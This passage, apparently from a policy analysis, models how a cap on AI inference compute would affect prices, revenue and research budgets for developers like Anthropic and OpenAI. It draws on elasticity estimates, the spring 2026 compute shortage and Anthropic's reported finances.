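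Developers could get around a cap on all inference, depending on how negotiators define the term. Under the EU's AI Act, inference during training counts as training compute, according to Ord. If negotiators used that definition, the cap would not cover inference for reinforcement learning and synthetic data. If they defined inference as running a model without changing it, a developer could avoid the cap by making a trivial change to the model after each batch of work. The cap could also hurt safety research, because testing a model for dangerous abilities means running it. Negotiators would probably have to exempt such tests and check that developers did not abuse the exemption.

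Under a serving-only cap, outsiders would also see less of what developers were doing, because fewer chips would go to AI use that the public can see and more would be left for use inside companies. Ord warns that a developer could use inference during training to make its leading model much more capable without anyone outside the company knowing. The AI Act's threshold leads to oversight only when a company puts the model on the European market. Ord proposes requiring companies to disclose their systems' current abilities and their plans for improving them, and governments could add such a rule to a cap.

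### Diminishing returns and too few researchers

Under the square-root rule, the 50 percent increase from halving OpenAI's serving would speed up research by only 22 percent. At Anthropic, a 25 percent increase would speed it up by 12 percent. OpenAI would gain more in the short run but has less money to keep paying for the chips.

The rule may be too generous for a sudden increase. Researchers have to think of experiments, set them up and interpret the results, and a developer cannot hire and train hundreds of them in a month. With more chips per person, researchers would run experiments they had not thought worth the compute. Some of these might turn out well, but on average they would be less useful than the ones already running.

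Other kinds of research need chips more than people. A team can have a model attempt ten times as many programming tasks, or train a larger version of a model, with few additional staff. AI agents can also take over some of the work of designing and running experiments. If they become good enough, the developer could use chips taken off serving to run agents that do the work it lacks researchers for. The shortage of researchers limits the speed-up now but may not limit it for long.

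### Leasing chips out or letting them go

A developer with spare chips could rent them to someone else. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now makes more than half its money this way and has given less priority to some of its own AI projects. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Anthropic pays SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month. That is about $9.3 billion a quarter, nearly as much as Anthropic's whole compute bill for the third quarter of 2026, so the figure probably includes deals that started later.

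SpaceX's choice shows that a developer does not always use its chips for research when it can. Smaller companies are making a similar choice. In December 2026, brokers reported that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had contracted for, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*.

How much a capped developer could earn by leasing out its spare chips would depend on whom the cap covered. If it bound only a few named developers, other companies could serve the customers those developers turned away, and would pay well for chips to do it. Demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the supply of inference in mid-2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Leasing would therefore be attractive, and fewer chips would go to research. If the cap covered everyone's serving, nobody could use the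 spare chips for customers, and the main parties left to rent them would be other developers who wanted them for research. Leased chips would then still go to research, but at a different company.

Developers could also let short-term contracts lapse. Such contracts made up about half of Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter. If they covered enough chips, Anthropic could give back as many as it took off serving and keep its research compute unchanged. It would save billions of dollars a quarter but lose the early speed-up. Mowshowitz finds a bet on self-improving AI in the company's prospectus, and that bet is a reason to keep the chips, at least while its savings last.

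Rented chips that AI developers gave up would go back to their owners, mostly large technology companies. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent at the start of 2024. If Anthropic gave up TPUs because it could no longer sell their output, Google could give them to DeepMind, and the research Anthropic stopped would continue there.

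## A worked example: prices, revenue and one developer's training budget under a cap

An inference cap would simultaneously change prices, a developer's income and how fast it spent its savings. A simple model can show how these effects combine for a developer much like Anthropic. The model starts with price, which determines how much the developer earns from the inference it may still sell.

### How a cap could raise revenue

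If developers may sell only half as much inference as customers want, customers will bid the price up until half of the use has gone. How far the price has to rise depends on the price elasticity of demand. Suppose the elasticity, e, is the same at every price, and the cap holds sales to a fraction k of what they would otherwise have been. The price then rises to k^(−1/e) times its old level. Revenue is price times quantity, so

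**revenue under the cap = k^(1 − 1/e) × revenue without the cap.**

The table shows the result when a cap halves sales.

| Elasticity | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times as high | doubles |
| 0.78 | 2.4 times as high | rises 22 percent |
| 1 | 2 times as high | unchanged |
| 1.11 | 1.9 times as high | falls 7 percent |
| 2 | 1.4 times as high | falls 29 percent |

A cap can therefore raise revenue. It also lowers serving costs, because the developer runs fewer chips for customers. If serving costs 18 cents per dollar of revenue, which is probably close to Anthropic's position in late 2026, halving the quantity sold would increase revenue minus serving costs at any elasticity of demand below about 1.15.

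### Estimates of the elasticity

Most of the evidence comes from the online marketplace OpenRouter. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (*The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, 2025) compared companies that host the same open-weight model on the same day. When a host's price was 1 percent higher, its use was about 1.1 percent lower. Part of that response may come from OpenRouter's software, which can send requests to cheaper hosts automatically.

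This estimate measures how readily customers switch between sellers of an identical product. Under a cap that covered every seller, customers could not avoid the higher price by switching, so the elasticity of the whole market matters more. Demirer and colleagues expect market elasticity to be substantially smaller than 1.1, at least in the short run.

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student thesis, estimated an elasticity of 0.78. Individual models' prices rarely change, so Lisk grouped each company's models into tiers and tracked each tier's average price over the 27 weeks ending in February 2026. The estimate rises to 1.10 if the market outside OpenRouter is assumed to be smaller.

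*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also finds that overall demand responds little to price. Companies with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists move to cheaper models. If a cap raised prices, hobbyists would probably be the first to stop using AI services.

Usage responds much more when a single developer changes its price. OpenAI discounted two of its models, Terra and Luna, in the summer of 2026. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, according to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*. Forkast reports an 80 percent price cut for Luna. If that was the discount that caused the increase, Luna's elasticity was about 1.6. But most of the share OpenAI gained came from other companies, so the discounts increased total use by much less.

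Demand may respond more to price over several years, as companies build products around cheap AI or abandon plans that have become too expensive. *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an essay by the venture capital firm Wing, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic cut the price of any given level of ability for years while their revenue multiplied. Wing concedes that this is not a measured elasticity. Models also improved in those years, which would have attracted customers even without the price cuts.

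However, the chief economist of the payments company Ramp told Fortune (2026) that cheaper tokens had not caused a surge in demand for the best models. Anthropic's price cuts also lowered its third-quarter revenue, though some of the extra use they encouraged may come later.

A reasonable guess is that elasticity would be near 1 in the first year of a cap and higher in later years. Revenue might hold steady or rise at first, then fall further behind what it would have been without the cap. But a long cap could require prices several times as high across the whole market, and nobody has observed how customers respond to an increase like that.

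### The spring 2026 shortage

The closest thing to a serving cap so far has been a shortage of chips. In late March 2026, heavy users of Claude began reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. Anthropic counted peak-hour use more heavily and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. It had already lowered the default setting for how much Claude thinks when writing code.

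Other developers also rationed computing capacity. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* reports that OpenAI closed its video generator, Sora, partly to free chips, and set daily limits for some subscribers. But OpenAI had more capacity to spare than Anthropic. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reports that when Anthropic restricted peak-hour use, OpenAI said it would double its own usage limits.

Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Scientific American that developers preferred usage limits to higher prices, so that everyone could keep using the product. He expected them to raise prices eventually. For subscribers, the limits worked like a price rise, because the same monthly fee bought less.

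Anthropic tried to charge heavy users more. Starting June 15, it planned to separate automated use from ordinary subscriptions and give subscribers a fixed monthly credit for automated use, from $20 on the cheapest plan to $200. It paused the change shortly before that date, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms*. By November, Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest top models each cost 20 percent less than their predecessors (Willison, 2026).

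Some business customers left Anthropic because of outages, according to Tech Brew, but others joined faster. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that in April Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, by Ramp's count. Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion in April and passed $50 billion on June 1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*.

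Anthropic's revenue rose 144 percent from the first quarter to the second, while its compute bill rose only 64 percent. The way it rationed compute may explain part of the difference. Its usage limits fell mainly on subscribers, who paid the same fees when they used less, and Anthropic could then sell the freed compute to customers who paid for every token. Those customers supplied 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers the other 21 percent, according to Sacra.

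A cap could have the same effect in its first months, but the shortage is weak evidence about a lasting cap, because Anthropic's capacity kept growing and it could rent more. Under a cap, Anthropic would run out of low-paying uses to cut. Rationing also restrained revenue in a way the formula does not account for. If developers kept their prices and turned customers away, revenue would fall in proportion to sales, whatever the elasticity.

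### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats all AI services as one product that every seller must restrict. If a cap covered only the leading developers, customers could still switch to open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that these models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed ones of similar measured ability, yet handled less than 30 percent of the traffic. Lisk found that when a model's price rises, customers move mostly to models of the same type, open or closed. These findings suggest that closed developers could raise prices without losing most of their customers.

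That protection may be weakening. By July 2026 Chinese models, most of them open-weight, handled 46 percent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, according to a CNBC investigation that Forkast cites. One of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost $0.87 per million output tokens, compared with $30 for OpenAI's Sol. If a cap raised the price of Sol several times over, customers would have even more reason to switch.

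The formula also leaves out gains in efficiency. OpenAI reports that its Sol model rewrote some of the low-level software that runs it and cut the cost of serving by 20 percent. If a cap limited the number of chips, and each chip produced 50 percent more output every year, a frozen allowance would provide 3.4 times as much output after three years. Customers would have more service than today but less than without the cap. If the cap limited output instead, efficiency gains would save developers money but give customers no extra service.

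The last omission is who collects the scarcity profit, the extra money that customers pay because the cap makes inference scarce. Suppose a developer sells 100 units of inference at $1 each, and each unit costs 18 cents in compute. Its surplus is $82. A cap then halves its sales, and at an elasticity of 1 the price rises to $2. Who gains depends on how governments and developers handle the shortage:

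- If governments give out the permits for free, the developer earns $100 from 50 units and pays $9 for compute. Its surplus rises to $91.
- If governments auction the permits and the bidders have equally good models, the bids rise to about $1.82 per unit. The governments collect the $91, and the developer has no surplus left.
- If the developer keeps its price at $1 and turns customers away, its surplus falls to $41. The customers it still serves get something worth $2 for $1.

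The auction could therefore hurt research more than the cap itself. A developer with a better model than its rivals would still keep part of its surplus, because it could charge more per unit than the bidder who set the permit price.

### How long the reserve would last

Anthropic could use its savings to pay for research if revenue fell. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to Sacra. Its share sale raised about $79.4 billion for the company, according to Oreskovic. Together these come to about $211 billion, before the banks' fees.

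The total could be higher, because seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, and the banks had an option that could bring in more. If the banks used the option in full, the reserve would be about $250 billion.

Compute cost Anthropic nearly $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. If it had no revenue and kept its compute spending flat, $211 billion would cover 5.3 years. But Epoch AI finds that this spending has been growing about fourfold a year. If it continues to do so, the total spent after T years, in billions of dollars, is

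**40 × (4^T − 1) / ln 4,**

which reaches 211 after about a year and a half. The larger reserve of $250 billion would add nearly a year at flat spending but little more than a month if spending quadrupled.

| What the reserve pays for | Flat compute spending | Compute spending quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 5.3 years | 1.5 years |
| Compute and about $18 billion a year of other cash costs | 3.6 years | 1.4 years |

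Anthropic's contracts would make flat spending difficult. Sacra counts $69.8 billion due in the twelve months after September and about $447.5 billion in total before 2031. If the payments after the first year are spread evenly, they come to about $116 billion a year. Without revenue, the reserve would cover the contracts for 2.2 years, or 1.9 years with other cash costs included. Anthropic could make the reserve last longer by cancelling the contracts that allow cancellation.

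Financing from Anthropic's suppliers would help less than its size suggests. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A cap could therefore take some of that money away just when Anthropic needed it. Anthropic could pay chip rent with Broadcom's notes, but interest of 9 percent a year would be added to the debt. If Anthropic borrowed all $42 billion at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

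No plausible cap would eliminate all revenue, so these figures show how long the savings would last in the worst case. The scenarios that follow combine the savings with continued sales.

### Three caps on an Anthropic-like developer

The model applies the budget identity, in which the training budget equals sales plus outside money minus other costs. It uses the following inputs.

| Input | Value | Basis |
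|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $68 billion a year | reported, third quarter times four |
| Compute | $40 billion a year | reported, third quarter times four, rounded |
| Other cash costs | $18 billion a year | calculated from reported figures |
| Reserve | $211 billion | reported |
| Serving's share of compute | 30 percent | assumed |
| Growth without a cap | revenue and all costs double every year | assumed |
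| Other cash costs under a cap | rise and fall with revenue | assumed |
| New shares and loans under a cap | none | assumed |

The serving share lies between the 27 percent implied by Anthropic's reported 85 percent margin and Downing's estimated upper limit of one third. Before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026) estimated a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. If compute were the only cost deducted, serving would have cost $6.5 billion, more than Anthropic's total compute bill of $5.6 billion. The estimate must therefore be too low or include other costs, such as the cloud companies' cut.

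With these inputs, the developer now spends $12 billion a year on serving and $28 billion on research compute. Without a cap, its spending on research compute would double each year for the next three years, to $56 billion, $112 billion and then $224 billion, and its revenue would cover all of it.

A mild cap lets serving compute grow by 50 percent a year. A moderate cap freezes it at today's level, and a severe cap halves it at once and then freezes it. The main version of the model assumes prices stay the same, as they mostly did in the spring shortage, so revenue changes in proportion to service. Both losses in the table are relative to the outcome without a cap. The last two columns show how much of the planned research the developer could not pay for.

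| Cap | Period | Service customers lose | Research cut, paid from sales only | Research cut, paid from sales and reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 1 year | 25 percent | none | none |
| Mild | 3 years | 49 percent | 31 percent | none |
| Moderate | 1 year | 50 percent | 32 percent | none |
| Moderate | 3 years | 79 percent | 71 percent | 17 percent |
| Severe | 1 year | 75 percent | 66 percent | none |
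| Severe | 3 years | 89 percent | 85 percent | 32 percent |

Customers lose a larger share than researchers in every row. Under the moderate cap, for example, the developer has $38 billion a year left from sales after paying for serving and other costs. In the first year it takes another $18 billion from its reserve and carries out all its planned research. Customers get half the service they would have bought.

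Most of this loss is growth that never happens. Under the moderate cap, current customers as a group keep the service they have today, and the people who lose most are those who would have started using AI later. Only the severe cap takes service away from current customers at the start.

Under the moderate cap, the cut in research comes late and suddenly. The developer can pay for the full plan for two years and for 70 percent of it in the third. By then the reserve is gone, and in the fourth year it can spend only $38 billion on research, a quarter of what it spent the year before. A careful developer would see this coming and cut research earlier and more gradually.

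The developer's compute contracts would limit how much it could slow down. Anthropic's come to about $70 billion in the first year. Serving would need only $12 billion of that, so $58 billion would go to research, slightly more than planned, even if the developer wanted to save money. Frozen sales and the reserve could cover the three-year total of about $302 billion with about $59 billion to spare. Under the severe cap, the money would run out late in the third year unless the developer cancelled or renegotiated some of the contracts.

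If the developer raised its prices and the elasticity were 2, sales would pay for all the planned research for three years under the mild cap. The cut to research would be 30 percent under the moderate cap and 48 percent under the severe one, and the reserve could cover either.

At an elasticity of 1, none of the caps would cut research spending, even without the reserve, because revenue would keep doubling while the cost of serving stayed low. Over three years, the developer would have $132 billion more for research under the moderate cap than without one. But the price of inference would have to be eight times as high in the third year. At November 2026 prices, a million output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $320 instead of $40. Prices that high seem unlikely to last, because customers would have strong reasons to find substitutes and governments would come under pressure to control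 prices.

The assumption that investors provide nothing is harsh, but the moderate cap would give them reason to invest less. PitchBook calculated that Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. With sales frozen at today's volume, prices would have to be five to seven times as high to bring in that much.

### A developer with a profitable parent

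Now suppose that the developer has the same AI business but no reserve, and belongs to a company whose other businesses bring in cash every year. The parent's operating cash flow is $150 billion in the first year, about the same as Amazon's. It grows by 23 percent a year, the trend that Epoch AI found for Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle combined. The parent gives its AI developer up to a quarter of this cash flow, a share assumed for this example.

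The table compares the two developers' spending on research compute under the moderate cap, with prices unchanged.

| Year | Plan without a cap ($ billion) | Independent developer with a reserve ($ billion) | Developer with a parent ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| 2 | 112 | 112 | 84 |
| 3 | 224 | 157 | 95 |
| 4 | 448 | 38 | 108 |

Over three years, the developer with a parent cuts its research by 40 percent, compared with 17 percent for the independent developer. But in the fourth year, it spends nearly three times as much as the independent developer because its parent keeps funding it. The three-year cut for the developer with a parent is 10 percent under the mild cap and 50 percent under the severe cap. Customers lose the same service as in the earlier case because the caps are the same.

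The parent could give more, but paying for the whole plan under the moderate cap would take 12 percent of its operating cash in the first year, 40 percent in the second and 82 percent in the third. By the fourth year, even all of its operating cash would not be enough. Several of the companies that could play this role were already spending about as much on data centers as they earned, so they would first have to stop building data centers for others.

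A rich parent therefore sustains research for longer than a reserve does, but at a lower level. A short cap would hardly affect either developer. Under a cap of four years or more, the independent developer would fall behind unless investors provided funding.

### Which input changes the answer most

The next table starts from the moderate cap over three years, with unchanged prices and the $211 billion reserve. Each row changes one input.

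| Change | Cut in research over three years |
|---|---|
| No change | 17 percent |
| Prices rise, with an elasticity of 2 | none |
| Serving takes half of compute instead of 30 percent | none |
| The developer raises another $80 billion from investors | none |
| The reserve is $250 billion | 7 percent |
| The developer has no reserve | 71 percent |
| An auction takes the whole serving surplus | 60 percent |
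| Revenue and costs would have grown 50 percent a year without the cap | none |
| Revenue and costs would have tripled every year without the cap | 70 percent |

The growth the developer had planned matters most. The cut to its training budget is zero if it had planned to grow 50 percent a year and 70 percent if it had planned to triple each year, although it has the same money in both cases. Customers lose 58 percent of the service they would have had in the first case, and 92 percent in the second.

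OpenAI, which depends on outside money at its current size, would be closer to the row without a reserve, and it would start with a loss that the model leaves out. Prices matter much more for such a developer than they appear to in the table. Without a reserve, the 71 percent cut would shrink to 30 percent at an elasticity of 2 and disappear at an elasticity of 1.

In the row where everything triples, the plan calls for about $1.1 trillion of compute in the third year. A developer might not raise or earn that much even without a cap, so some of the 70 percent cut would probably have happened anyway.
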